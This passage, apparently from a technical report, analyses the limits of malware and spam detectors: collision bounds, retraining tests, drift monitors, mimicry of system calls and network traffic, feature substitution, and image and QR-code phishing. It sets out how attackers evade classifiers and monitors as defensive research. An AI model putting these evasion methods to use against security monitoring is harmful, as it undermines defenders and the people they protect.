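A classifier can always get one of the two right, or get each right half the time, but it can't do well on both. The proof assumes only that h receives z, so it applies to a linear rule, a decision tree or a neural network of any size.

The converse also holds. If every chance is between 0 and 1, and the two chances joined by each line in the graph add up to at most 1, some classifier achieves them. Bhagoji and colleagues construct one by taking all the examples that can reach a given feature value and assigning the first class the highest probability that any of them requires. The limit is therefore exact with the complete graph, and a defender can find it by choosing the chances that minimise the expected loss under those constraints.

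The number of lines matters less than how they are arranged. If one benign file collides with three malicious ones, a classifier can give up the benign file and get the other three right. If three malicious files each collide with a different benign file, it must give up at least three. In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files and 600 separate colliding pairs, missed attacks and false alarms add up to at least 600. Dividing by 1,000 gives

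detection rate ≤ false positive rate + 0.4.

This bound has the same form as the one for a fixed attack, with the share of unpaired files replacing TV. At 1% false positives, no classifier using those features is guaranteed to catch more than 41%.

### How a feature map brings two inputs closer

Bhagoji and colleagues give an example with two inputs of different classes, u = (1,4) and v = (9,−5). They differ by 8 in the first coordinate and by 9 in the second, so they are √(64 + 81), or about 12.04, apart. If a classifier receives both coordinates, the attacker has to move the two inputs to the same point. Meeting at the midpoint, (5,−0.5), keeps the larger of the two moves as small as possible, with each input moving about 6.02.

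If the feature map replaces every negative coordinate with 0, it discards how far below zero that coordinate was, so v no longer has to move up to meet u. Neural networks apply this operation, known as ReLU, between their layers. The attacker moves u 3 across and 4 down to (4,0), a distance of 5, and moves v 5 across to (4,−5). Both now have the features (4,0).

The two inputs cannot collide in feature space unless at least one of them moves by 5 or more. Keeping both second coordinates positive would require v to rise by more than 5. Otherwise u has to fall by at least 4, and the two inputs together have to close a gap of 8 in the first coordinate. If u covers a distance a of that gap, it moves √(16 + a²) in total and v moves 8 − a. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at a = 3, where both are 5. If an attacker can move each input by up to 5.5, a classifier on the raw coordinates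 can still get both inputs right, but no classifier on the features can.

A linear layer can have a similar effect. If the feature map kept only the first coordinate, the gap would be 8 and a budget of 4 would be enough. Bhagoji and colleagues show that only the part of the difference between u and v that the layer preserves counts towards the budget, at least when the budget is a straight-line distance.

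In malware detection, attackers normally alter only their own files, so the benign input doesn't move. The framework can represent this because the defender can set a separate movement limit for each input, including zero. In the example, if u is the malware, it must move √80, or about 8.94, to match v's features, (9,0), compared with 12.04 on the raw coordinates. If v is the malware, it must match (1,4). Both of those coordinates are positive, so v must move the full 12.04 and the feature map doesn't shorten the move. A bound that lets both classes move may therefore make a malware detector look more vulnerable than it is.

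The distance between two feature vectors is also an unreliable measure of the budget an attacker needs to make them collide. Bhagoji and colleagues consider a feature map that records only a point's angle as seen from the origin. With a budget of 1, an attacker can turn a point at distance 10 by less than 6 degrees, but can move a point at distance 0.5 to any angle, even if the two points start with the same features. A defender has to use the inputs to work out how much effort a collision takes.

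### Tests on neural networks

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained small networks, froze the first few layers as the feature map, and looked for collisions between pairs of training images. They used the resulting graph to compute the lowest loss that any classifier on those frozen layers could reach, and compared it with the lowest loss for classifiers on the raw pixels.

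The main network was fully connected, with layers of 300 and 200 units before the output. Holding its first linear layer fixed raised the lowest possible loss above the value for raw pixels, and including the ReLU step that followed raised this minimum significantly further. The outputs of that ReLU step were mostly zeros, which makes collisions easier to find. The second linear layer added little, but the second ReLU step had a measurable effect, especially in a network with ordinary training.

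Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide also had less robust features. In a separate convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, the first linear layer did no harm. It produced far more values than the image had pixels, so it didn't have to discard anything. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from layers that reduce the effective number of dimensions.

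Collisions may not be the only reason narrow layers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent many classes in a narrow layer. The directions for the classes then can't all be at right angles, so a push towards one class also changes the evidence for others. An attacker can exploit this without causing a collision, so a later classifier might in principle still tell the inputs apart.

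Adversarial training produced more robust features than ordinary training. This fits the theory, because training the whole network changes the feature map as well as the classifier on top. If a detector uses hand-chosen keyword counts, adversarial training can't change what gets counted. However, some layers from networks trained against a larger attack budget were less robust than layers trained against a smaller one.

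These experiments show that the limit can matter in trained networks, but the networks were very small by current standards, and the method doesn't cover networks with attention, the core mechanism of today's language models. The inputs were also images that could be changed only within a set distance, rather than files that must still work after being changed.

The computed bounds may also be loose. A ReLU network computes a different linear function in each of many regions. The search finds the collision that needs the smallest changes to the inputs in one region, moves to a neighbouring region if it expects to find a better one there, and stops when it can't improve. It may miss a better collision elsewhere. Every collision it reports is real, so the lower bound on the loss remains valid, but a missing line in the graph doesn't prove that two inputs are safe from collision.

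The choice of data matters for the same reason. In the 2021 work on raw images, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound rose as they added samples, because more samples meant more overlaps. With 5,000 images per class, the bound was still zero up to a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They warn that a classifier with zero loss on these images might do badly on new ones.

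### When actual classifiers fall short of the limit

In many experiments, classifiers do much worse than the limit requires. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a CIFAR-10 task with three classes (planes, birds and ships). At an attack budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, a standard form of adversarial training couldn't get the error much below 60%, compared with 67% for guessing.

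On MNIST, one of the best models of the time with formally verified robustness had an error of 27% at a budget of 1.52, and on CIFAR-10 another had an error of 60% at a budget of 1.0. The computed lower bound was zero in both cases. Larger networks brought small improvements at small budgets and none at large ones. The bound applies to the training images and may be too low for new ones, but collisions among the training images can't explain the failures. The cause must lie in the model class, the training, or how well the models generalise.

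Dai and colleagues also studied problems with more than two classes. If an attacker can make any two of three equally common examples collide, but not all three at the same point, a classifier can still get each right half the time. If all three can meet at one point, it gets each right only a third of the time on average. A conflict graph for several classes must therefore record groups of three or more as well as pairs, and the computation needed grows quickly. Leaving out the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound, and at small budgets it made little difference in their tests. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) uses a similar shortcut to speed up the calculation.

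*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends exact bounds for classification with several classes to the loss functions that engineers train with, such as cross-entropy. The resulting bound holds for any family of models, because the best of all classifiers is at least as good as the best in any one family. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) derives computable limits for a given finite dataset. These limits hold for a broad class of models that includes all continuous ones.

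A limit computed from a finite dataset can mislead, though, because a small measurement error in the data could change it substantially. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes that an attacker can bring together at a single point, so the lowest possible error is 2/3. Moving one class slightly takes it out of the attacker's reach and reduces the lowest possible error to 1/3, however small the move.

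In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) make the same collision argument about systems that predict what will happen after a robot acts. An encoder compresses the camera image into a short code, and a predictor works out the next code. They prove that no predictor can be right about two different situations if altered images of them can get the same code and some action has different results in each. Adversarial training of the predictor doesn't help, but adversarial training of the encoder improved robustness in all four types of system they tested.

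Their theorem applies only if the two codes are identical, while their attack only pushes them as close together as it can. If the codes remain slightly different, a predictor that reacts to tiny differences could in theory separate them, although it might also react to harmless noise. For malware too, a near-collision is evidence that detection will be difficult, but it doesn't prove that every detector must fail.

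### A checklist

Whether retraining can work depends on the target, so a defender should first fix a detection rate D and an acceptable false positive rate F. If the feature map stays the same and the detector judges each input separately, retraining must fail to reach the target in any of these cases:

- The attack is fixed, and the total variation distance between altered malware and benign files is less than D − F.
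- The attacker can choose, and so many malicious files can collide with separate benign files that the unpaired share is less than D − F (with equal numbers of both in the test).
- Malware copies a group of benign files that the defender can't afford to flag, and the distance within that group is too small for the false positive rate allowed there.
- The detector has a model-class limit, so no rule in its model class reaches the target.

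For the first three, the malicious versions must be working files, not just altered feature vectors.

Retraining has merely failed so far if the evidence is of the following kind:

- The defender has only a few samples of the attack, or has tried only one training method.
- Another classifier on the same features reaches the target on fresh samples of the same attack. That shows that the distance is at least D − F, apart from sampling error.
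- The classifier's error is well above the computed lower bound, as in the image experiments.
- The search for collisions found few or none, or found only near-collisions. This leaves open whether a better classifier exists.

The first list is hard to apply because the defender rarely knows the two distributions. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that the classifier with the lowest error is available only when both distributions are known, so in practice the defender has to estimate the lowest possible error from samples.

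## How can a defender tell which kind of blind spot it faces?

When malware gets past a detector, the defender can't tell from the evasion alone whether the cause is a training gap, a model-class limit or a feature blind spot. Four tests help distinguish these causes: retraining the detector and attacking it again, fitting a much richer model on the same features, looking for benign and malicious files with identical features, and estimating how much the benign and malicious distributions overlap. Each test can mislead, and a failed repair is especially easy to misread.

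### Retrain and attack again

The defender adds manipulated malware to the training data and retrains the same type of model on the same features, at the same false positive rate. The defender then tests the new detector on fresh files from the original attack and on a new attack aimed at the new detector. If detection recovers against both, the failure was a training gap, at least for that attacker. If it recovers only against the original attack, the attacker has found another way to evade the detector, which may be another training gap or a feature blind spot.

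If the original attack still works after retraining, the defender can check how the detector scores the manipulated samples it trained on. If the detector catches those but misses new ones, it probably needs more samples or more varied ones. If it misses the training samples too, it more likely can't separate them from benign files, unless there were so few that training gave them almost no weight.

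Maiorca and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on FlashBuster, their detector for malicious Flash files. They used 6,635 files containing scripts, 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign. FlashBuster counts structural elements, such as frames and fonts, and uses of Flash's built-in functions. From 4,738 counts, they kept the 50 that best distinguished the two classes, and they capped each count at 10. On ordinary files, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) caught more than 98% of the malware at a false positive rate of 2%. A support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary did about as well.

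Their attack could only add content, because removing a frame or a script might break the file. It modified feature vectors rather than files, though they also built a few altered files by hand to show that this could be done. At a false positive rate of 5%, the SVMs caught none of the malware after 100 additions, and the random forest caught 40%.

Maiorca and colleagues then took 1,000 malicious training files, made versions of each with 50, 100 and 150 changes, and retrained the curved SVM and the random forest with these 3,000 extra samples. A new round of attacks succeeded almost as well as before. The researchers concluded that the attacks had become indistinguishable from benign files, so only additional features could help.

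Another of their results fits badly with that conclusion. Each training set had only about 2,200 benign files, fewer than the 3,000 attack samples they added. If the attack samples had shared the feature values of benign files, a retrained classifier would have had to flag many benign files. But its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, and Maiorca and colleagues took this to mean that the attack samples were still "considerably different" from benign data. So the first wave of attacks seems to have exploited a training gap. The attacks on the retrained detector may have exploited another kind of blind spot, but one round of retraining isn't enough to tell, and the PDF detectors described earlier went through as many as ten.

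Retraining also helped against malware that had not been manipulated for the experiment. Maiorca and colleagues trained on 1,422 malicious files from before 2016 and all the benign files, then tested on 787 malicious files from 2016. Adding attack samples to the training set raised the curved SVM's detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1% and the random forest's from 65.7% to 75%. They suggest that new malware mostly consists of small variations on old malware, and that the artificial changes happened to resemble those variations. However, the test set had no benign files, so part of the gain could come from the retrained classifiers flagging more files of any kind.

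### When the retraining samples are wrong

Retraining can fail because the added samples don't resemble the real attack. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* gives a clear example with MaMaDroid, a detector for Android malware. MaMaDroid maps which parts of an app call which others, and its features are the probabilities of passing from one package of code to another. The attack moves code between packages, which shifts probability from some features to others while the app keeps working.

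The original detector caught none of the manipulated apps. The researchers then retrained it in two ways, each time starting from 40 malicious apps and testing on 100 others. The first method changed feature values directly, either by setting randomly chosen features to extreme values or by adjusting them in small steps to lower the malware score. The retrained detector still caught none. The second method used real apps that the attack had modified, and detection rose to 77% against one version of the attack and 96% against another. A detector retrained on either version did equally well against both.

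MaMaDroid's features and the type of model were the same in both cases, so the failure lay in the training data. The simulated changes altered features one at a time, while the real ones moved values between features in patterns the simulations never produced. A defender who had tried only the simulated changes might have wrongly concluded that the features were useless against this attack.

The recovery is better evidence about the cause than about how useful the repaired detector would be. The area under the ROC curve on ordinary apps stayed above 0.9, but a detector with that score could still produce far too many false alarms. The attack also moved code at random, or according to statistics from the attacker's own samples, without adapting to the retrained detector, so nobody tested whether an attacker targeting that detector could evade it.

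### Fit a richer model on the same features

If retraining fails even with good samples, the defender can train a model class with many more possible rules, such as a large set of decision trees or a neural network, on the same features and data. If this model reaches the target on fresh samples of the attack while the retrained original doesn't, the features held enough information and the original had a model-class limit.

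A defender can tell whether the features separate the classes only by testing on samples that weren't used in training. A perfect score on the training set doesn't show this, because a decision tree that keeps splitting can fit any training data in which no two files of different classes have identical features, even if the labels are random.

A defender must also test the richer model against an attack designed for it. In the FlashBuster experiment, the random forest still caught 40% of the attacks when the SVMs caught none, but Maiorca and colleagues had designed those attacks against a curved SVM. They reused them on the forest because their method needs a smooth score, and a forest's score changes in steps. They caution that a direct attack might evade forests more often, so the forest's better result doesn't establish that the SVMs were too simple.

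A defender should also retrain both models the same way before comparing them. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* tested two detectors that use the features of Drebin, an Android detector that records which components, permissions and commands an app contains. One was a linear SVM and the other a neural network with two hidden layers of 160 units. The table shows the percentage of 100 manipulated apps that each detector caught before and after retraining on real apps altered by the same attack.

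| What the attack conceals | SVM before | SVM after | Network before | Network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious function calls, text and addresses | 65 | 90 | 77 | 80 |
| Fixed text in the code | 80 | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| All permission requests | 42 | 88 | 61 | 88 |
| Some permission requests | 47 | 84 | 59 | 81 |

Before retraining, the network did better than the SVM against every attack, by as much as 19 apps in 100. After retraining, the SVM caught at least as many apps as the network, so most of its earlier weakness came from a training gap rather than from the linear model, which a defender might have blamed. Differences of a few apps mean little, because the network's result is given as 61 in one part of the paper and 58 in another.

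A defender could misread the second attack's numbers in another way. The attack encrypts text that Drebin may not record, so the feature vector may hardly change. Some of the 16 apps the network missed might have escaped detection even without the attack. To check this, the defender needs the detection rate on the same apps before manipulation.

If the richer model fails too, a feature blind spot becomes more likely, but the model may just lack data, because more flexible models often need more samples and the defender may have only a few dozen examples of a new attack. Failure across very different models is somewhat better evidence of a feature blind spot. With MaMaDroid, four types of model (two nearest-neighbour classifiers, a decision tree and a random forest) gave similar results, including the failure after simulated retraining. So even agreement can mislead if all the models were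 trained on the same unsuitable samples.

### Look for identical features

The most direct evidence of a feature blind spot is a malicious file and a benign file with the same feature vector. The defender can compute the vector of every file in a test set, group files with matching vectors, and look for groups that contain both classes.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 manipulated malicious files and 1,000 benign ones, and 300 of the malicious files share a single feature vector with 20 of the benign files. Every other vector belongs to one class only. A classifier that labels the shared vector benign misses 30% of the malware, and one that flags it has a false positive rate of 2%. If the defender can accept only 1%, the best any algorithm can do on this test set is flag half the files in the shared group at random, for a detection rate of 70% + 15% = 85%.

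Before concluding that the features are at fault, the defender should check the files behind each match. One file may have the wrong label, since malware often goes unrecognised when it first appears. The parser may also have failed on both files and produced the same empty vector, which a better parser would fix. The comparison should use the features as the classifier receives them. For example, FlashBuster's cap gives a file with 10 fonts and a file with 500 fonts the same font count.

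Finding no matches is much weaker evidence than finding some. Suppose that malware and benign files both have each of 30 yes-or-no features with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The two distributions are identical, so no classifier can do better than guess. But 1,000 files from each class form a million pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 1.07 billion chance of matching. The expected number of matches is about 0.001, so the defender would almost certainly find none. Adding a feature such as exact file size makes matches even rarer, without necessarily making the classes easier to tell apart.

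The defender can instead ask which matches an attacker could create. If the attacker can only add content, a malicious file can reach a benign file's vector only if none of its counts is higher than the benign file's. For example, a malicious file with the counts (2, 0, 3) could reach (5, 1, 3) with four additions, but it could never reach (1, 4, 6) because the first count would have to fall. Searching all pairs of malicious and benign files gives the possible collisions for a given number of additions, which the defender can add to a conflict graph like the one described earlier. Someone still has to confirm some of these matches with working files.

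### Estimate the overlap

If a classifier catches 60% of the manipulated malware at a false positive rate of 5% on fresh samples, the total variation distance is at least about 0.55, which rules out a complete feature blind spot. To show that no classifier could do better, a defender needs an upper limit on the distance, which ordinary samples rarely provide. In the example with 30 features, a defender who counted directly would find no shared vectors and estimate the distance as 1, although its true value is 0.

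Maiorca and colleagues used another measure of overlap, the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*. With M(x) and B(x) again the shares of manipulated malware and benign files that have the feature values x,

BC = Σ √(M(x)B(x)).

It is 0 if the distributions have no values in common and 1 if they are identical. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than the square root of their product, so for equal class shares

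lowest error = ½ Σ min(M(x), B(x)) ≤ ½ BC.

They computed ½ BC before and after each attack and called the difference the mimicry parameter, m. They use m to approximate the feature vulnerability in the error formula, which is how much the attack raised the irreducible error. The values of m for attacks on the curved SVM were as follows:

| Changes to each file | m, original SVM | m, retrained SVM |
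|---|---|---|
| 50 | .045 | .081 |
| 100 | .076 | .131 |

Attacks that made more changes came closer to benign files, and with the same number of changes, attacks on the retrained SVM came closer than those on the original. A plausible explanation is that retraining closed off the easier routes through empty regions of the feature space, so the attack had to imitate benign files instead. This does not establish that the attacks became indistinguishable from benign files.

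To get these values, Maiorca and colleagues assumed that both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread in every direction. The coefficient then depends only on the distance d between the average malicious vector and the average benign vector, measured in standard deviations:

BC = exp(−d²/8).

Capped counts, many of them zero, don't follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. Two classes can also have the same average without overlapping at all. In the four-position example, benign files lay at (0,0) and (1,1), and one attack put half the malware at (0,1) and half at (1,0). Both averages are (½,½), so this formula gives a coefficient of 1 (complete overlap), although the true coefficient is 0.

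The second weakness is that m compares two upper bounds, and a bound can rise while the error falls. Suppose that before an attack, 10% of each class is distributed identically and the rest is completely separate. The coefficient is 0.1 and the lowest error is 5%. After the attack, the only useful feature is a yes-or-no one that 96% of the malware and 4% of the benign files have. The coefficient is now 2√(0.96 × 0.04), or about 0.39, so m is about .146, higher than any value in the table. Yet the lowest error has fallen to 4%. m therefore relies on the assumption that the data are Gaussian with equal spread, under which this couldn't happen because d would determine both the coefficient and the lowest error.

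Even at face value, the numbers don't support the claim that better learning is hopeless. With equal numbers of both classes, a detector that flags 5% of benign files and catches no malware has an error of 52.5%. Before the attack, the curved SVM's error at that false positive rate was roughly 3.5%, so the attack added about 49 points. If .076 measured the rise in irreducible error after 100 changes, the features would account for 7.6 points, less than a sixth of that increase. The rest would be learning vulnerability, which a better classifier could remove.

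Maiorca and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on the coefficient. An attacker who can only add content can't hide a feature that is common in malware and rare in benign files. They report that none of the 50 features was much more frequent in malware than in benign files, so there was no single feature the attacker needed to remove. That makes a feature blind spot plausible, although a combination of features could still distinguish the malware. Counting the benign vectors that each malicious file could reach by additions would test this much more directly than comparing averages.

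### Why a drift monitor can miss evasion

Many defenders also run a drift monitor, a program that compares recent inputs, or the detector's scores for them, with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ. A new blind spot can appear without setting off the alarm, because monitors are best at detecting files unlike anything in the training data. Such files are typical of a training gap. Mimicry gives malware feature values that are common among benign files, so the monitor may not flag it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warned that most drift detectors treat changes in the data as independent of the deployed classifier, although attackers choose their changes to evade it.

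A monitor can miss some changes because of how it compares data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that a monitor comparing two adjacent windows of equal length misses any pattern that repeats with exactly that length. If it compares each week with the week before, an attack that follows the same schedule every week causes no alarm once it has run for both weeks. They also note that a test that checks each feature separately misses changes in how features occur together. For example, if all the files at (0,0) and (1,1) moved to (0,1) and (1,0), each feature would still be 1 in half the files.

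Two studies from 2026 tested whether attackers can evade a malware classifier and a monitor together. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, used a public collection of about 134,000 Windows programs with 2,381 features each. They gave the attacker full access to the classifier and changed feature vectors, not working files. Then they compared the classifier's scores for the original malware with its scores for the altered malware. One of their measures was the population stability index, which sorts scores into bins and computes

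PSI = Σ (c − r) ln(c/r),

where r is the share of original malware in a bin and c the share of altered malware. Analysts usually regard values above 0.25 as a large shift.

With a tiny budget, three of the six versions of the attack triggered none of the drift measures, but only about 3% of the malware passed as benign. That figure includes malware the classifier would have missed without any changes, so the attack may have achieved hardly any evasion. With a budget 200 times as large, 72% passed, and the average PSI was .511. This suggests that successful evasion is hard to hide, but more evasion doesn't always mean more drift. With twice that budget and a penalty for straying from the original malware's features, 95% passed at a lower average PSI of .333.

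Those averages are strangely low. If the share of malware that passes as benign rises from 3% to 72%, that change alone gives a PSI of about 3, provided a bin edge falls at the decision threshold. A monitor with well-placed bins might therefore have produced a much stronger signal in this experiment.

In practice the signal would be far weaker, because malware is mixed with a much larger number of benign files. On the mail gateway described earlier, the detector flags about 10,945 of 1,001,000 files a week. If every malicious file began to evade it, that number would fall to about 10,000. With files sorted into flagged and passed, the PSI would be about 0.0001, too small to notice among ordinary weekly changes.

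Yang, Lie and Papernot tested a more realistic setting in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). From a month's intake of about 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android apps, an analyst inspects the 500 files that a monitor ranks as most unusual. Malware succeeds only if the classifier labels it benign and the monitor doesn't rank it among those 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, uses it to build substitute models, and can raise feature values but not lower them. For Windows programs, the attacker can change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

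Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. When the attacker could change each of the 17 features by up to a quarter of its normal range, about 78% of the Windows malware evaded it, and at three quarters of the range all of it did. A monitor called CADE was then added, which compresses each file into a short code and measures how far the code lies from the centre of the nearest class. Very large changes produced codes far from both classes, so beyond a certain size they made the attack less successful against the classifier and CADE together.

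A second monitor, Transcendent, was easier to fool with large changes. In this set-up, it measures how typical a file is of its predicted class by the file's distance from the decision boundary. A file far out on the benign side therefore counts as typically benign, even if no known benign file is near it. CADE would flag the same file. A monitor like CADE can cover some training gaps, but one that relies on the boundary may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

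Both monitors probably performed better in this experiment than they would during a large attack. Yang and colleagues compared each altered file with a cut-off taken from a month of unaltered files, as if it were the only altered file. If thousands of altered files arrived together, only 500 files could be inspected, so most of the altered ones would go uninspected however unusual they looked.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) notes that a defender can't know in advance whether a change comes from an attack or from ordinary drift, such as a new version of a popular program. To find mimicry, the defender needs labels for files that looked normal, but random checks seldom find the malicious ones. If all 1,000 malicious files on the gateway got through, an analyst who inspected 500 of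 the passed files at random would expect to find one about every two weeks. Later verdicts from other products are a more practical source of samples for the tests above. In EMBER2024, for example, repeat scans exposed the files that were initially missed.

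## How do attackers change what the features record?

An attacker can add harmless content to a malicious input, replace a feature the detector uses with another that serves the same purpose, move the harmful content somewhere the features don't cover, or prevent the detector from reading it. Each method can make the features of malicious and benign inputs more similar. The methods differ in what they require of the attacker and in how much evidence there is that real attackers use them.

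### Imitating a program's normal behaviour

Stide, the detector that stores short sequences of system calls, accepts any run whose sequences are all in its database. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) examined whether an attacker could do harm using only familiar sequences. They tested pH, a relative of stide that slows a program down when its calls look unusual. The delay doubles with every unfamiliar six-call sequence among the last 128 calls, so ten such sequences delay a call by 1,024 time units.

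An attack can run without a mismatch if and only if pH accepts at least one of the call sequences that carry it out. There are many ways to carry out the attack because an attacker can pad it with calls that have no effect. pH records which calls a program made, but not their parameters or whether they succeeded, and Wagner and Soto found that almost any call could serve as padding.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server, then took an existing attack on that server, which pH detected. Their search program found no way to disguise the attack, because it needed three calls that would always cause a mismatch. One of these calls starts another program, which would have given the intruder a command line. Wagner and Soto therefore changed the attack to add an account to the password file instead. This time the search found a sequence of about 135 calls, only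 eight of which belonged to the attack. Stide's stricter matching found no mismatches in the sequence either.

The defender could delete some of the sequence's six-call pieces from the database, but this would cause false alarms because the server also produces those pieces in normal use.

Wagner and Soto never built the sequence into a working attack or ran it on a protected computer, and they studied only one attack on one server. They also assumed that the attacker knew most of the database and could take over the server without making any unusual calls. So they showed that the features of an attack can match those of normal use, but not how often an intruder could manage this in practice. The database also restricted the attacker, who had to give up the command line.

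### Matching the bytes of normal traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to network traffic. It targeted PAYL, a detector that records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and flags packets that deviate too far from the average. A second version of PAYL counts pairs of adjacent bytes.

Attackers already had tools that gave every copy of an attack different bytes, which defeats detectors that look for a fixed pattern. But the copies still didn't look like normal traffic. One such tool, CLET, added padding to bring the byte frequencies closer to normal. Fogla and colleagues trained the detector PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department and tested it on attacks from CLET. PAYL could catch every attack with fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 packets.

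Their own attack re-encoded the harmful code in bytes that are common in normal traffic, then added padding to correct the remaining differences in byte frequency. It needed only 8 to 40 normal packets to estimate the normal frequencies. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack spread over three packets of 1,460 bytes evaded the version of PAYL that counts single bytes, and two packets were enough to evade the version that counts byte pairs.

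Accepting more false alarms didn't solve the problem. At a false positive rate of 10%, the department's roughly 311,000 packets a day would have produced about 31,000 false alarms, and the same numbers of 1,460-byte packets still got through. With 418-byte packets, the attacker needed 17 against single bytes and 12 against pairs, so a lower threshold did make the attack larger.

Counting byte pairs instead of single bytes gave PAYL more information but made the attack hardly more difficult. Blended packets scored higher on pairs, but normal packets did too, so the defender had to raise the threshold to match. New features help only if they separate the attack from normal traffic better than the old ones did.

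Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which detector the target used and already controlled a computer that exchanged traffic with the target. They acknowledged that detectors that look for executable code inside packets might still catch the attack.

### Replacing a watched feature

If a spam filter counts the word "money" as evidence of spam, a spammer can write "cash" instead. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies this kind of attack, in which the attacker replaces one feature with another that has the same effect for the attacker.

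Earlier work measured the attacker's cost by adding up all the changes to the features. If xᴬ is the message the attacker would like to send and x′ the one they actually send, the cost is

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᴬᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. With every aᵢ equal to 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears. An attacker with a budget of 5 can make two such swaps. Li and Vorobeychik instead put interchangeable words and spellings into groups, and a swap within a group costs nothing. The same attacker can then make as many swaps as the groups allow.

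Assuming that swaps have no drawback for the attacker is extreme, because the message still has to convince its reader. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, found in user studies with 470 participants that people noticed added typing errors more readily than replaced backgrounds. A misspelt word may therefore get past the filter but put off the victim.

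Detectors that use few features are especially vulnerable to substitution. Designers often drop features that add little accuracy on ordinary test data, to save computation and reduce the risk of fitting noise. Suppose a filter records "money" but not "cash", because few spam messages in the training data used "cash". A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" can give a message the same features as a harmless message that contains neither word. Retraining can't fix this blind spot, because the filter doesn't record "cash". If the filter recorded both words, retraining could give "cash" more weight.

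Li and Vorobeychik tested four kinds of classifier on emails from the energy company Enron, using between 5 and 1,000 features. Without an attack, each classifier's error typically stopped falling once it had a certain number of features. When the researchers simulated an attacker, the best number of features was usually higher. If much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error.

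Their simpler remedy replaces each group of interchangeable features with a single feature that is on if any member of the group appears, so swapping one member for another doesn't change its value. On the Enron emails, this often did better than two existing methods designed for adversarial settings. On the Ling-spam collection, it did relatively poorly, although even an ordinary classifier had a fairly low error there. The method also depends on the defender listing the right substitutes.

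Their other remedy keeps the original features and chooses a linear rule that anticipates the attacker's response. Training minimises

α · (loss on harmless mail) + (1 − α) · (loss on spam after the attackers respond) + λ Σ |wᵢ|.

The number α sets the balance between false alarms and missed spam, and the last term pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The training program fits a rule, computes the attacks that would evade it, adds them to a list and fits the rule again, until it finds no new attacks. This method had the lowest error on all three collections in the study. As the simulated attackers became stronger, the rules it chose used more features. But in the main comparisons the attackers could try only 5 or 10 messages against the filter, while a real spammer can send many more.

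### Image spam and QR codes

In the mid-2000s, many spammers moved their advertisements from the text of an email to an attached picture. People could still read the message, but a filter that scored words received either no text or harmless filler. Retraining on those emails could teach the filter to distrust short messages with pictures, but many families and businesses send those too.

Defenders first ran text-recognition software on the pictures and passed the recovered words to the existing filter. Spammers then distorted the letters and added background noise. People could still read the text, but the software often could not. Defenders also stored fingerprints of known spam images, so spammers made small random changes to every copy.

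QR codes let phishers hide a web address in the same way. The victim points a phone camera at the code, and the phone opens a fake sign-in page. A filter that extracts links from the text finds none, and the phone is often outside the company's web protection.

Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, and QR-code phishing grew faster than any other type. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft's count of QR-code attacks rose 146%, from 7.6 million in January to 18.7 million in March. Digital Today reports that the March figure was the highest in a year.

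QR code phishing was still rare compared with other kinds. Microsoft's monthly phishing total fell from 2.9 billion to 2.6 billion over the same period, while the share using QR codes grew from about 0.3% to about 0.7%. Ordinary links accounted for 78% of email threats. These figures count only what Microsoft detected, so some of the growth may come from better detection of QR codes.

Defenders can respond by decoding the QR code and checking the address like any other link, but the filter first has to find the code, which may be inside an attachment. By March, PDF attachments carried 70% of QR-code phishing, according to SQ Magazine. Codes placed directly in the email body also increased more than fourfold between February and March. In one campaign during the 2026 tax season, Microsoft found that every recipient got a different document, with their name in the text and their email address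 in the hidden link. A filter that looked for exact copies of a known malicious file would have missed the other versions.

Even if a scanner decodes an address correctly, it may not reach the harmful page. Some phishers put a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, in front of that page. The scanner then records the features of a CAPTCHA page, which many legitimate sites also use. SQ Magazine reports 11.9 million such attacks in March, up 125% in a month. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign against tens of thousands of users that combined CAPTCHAs with several intermediate pages, which helped filter out automated defences.

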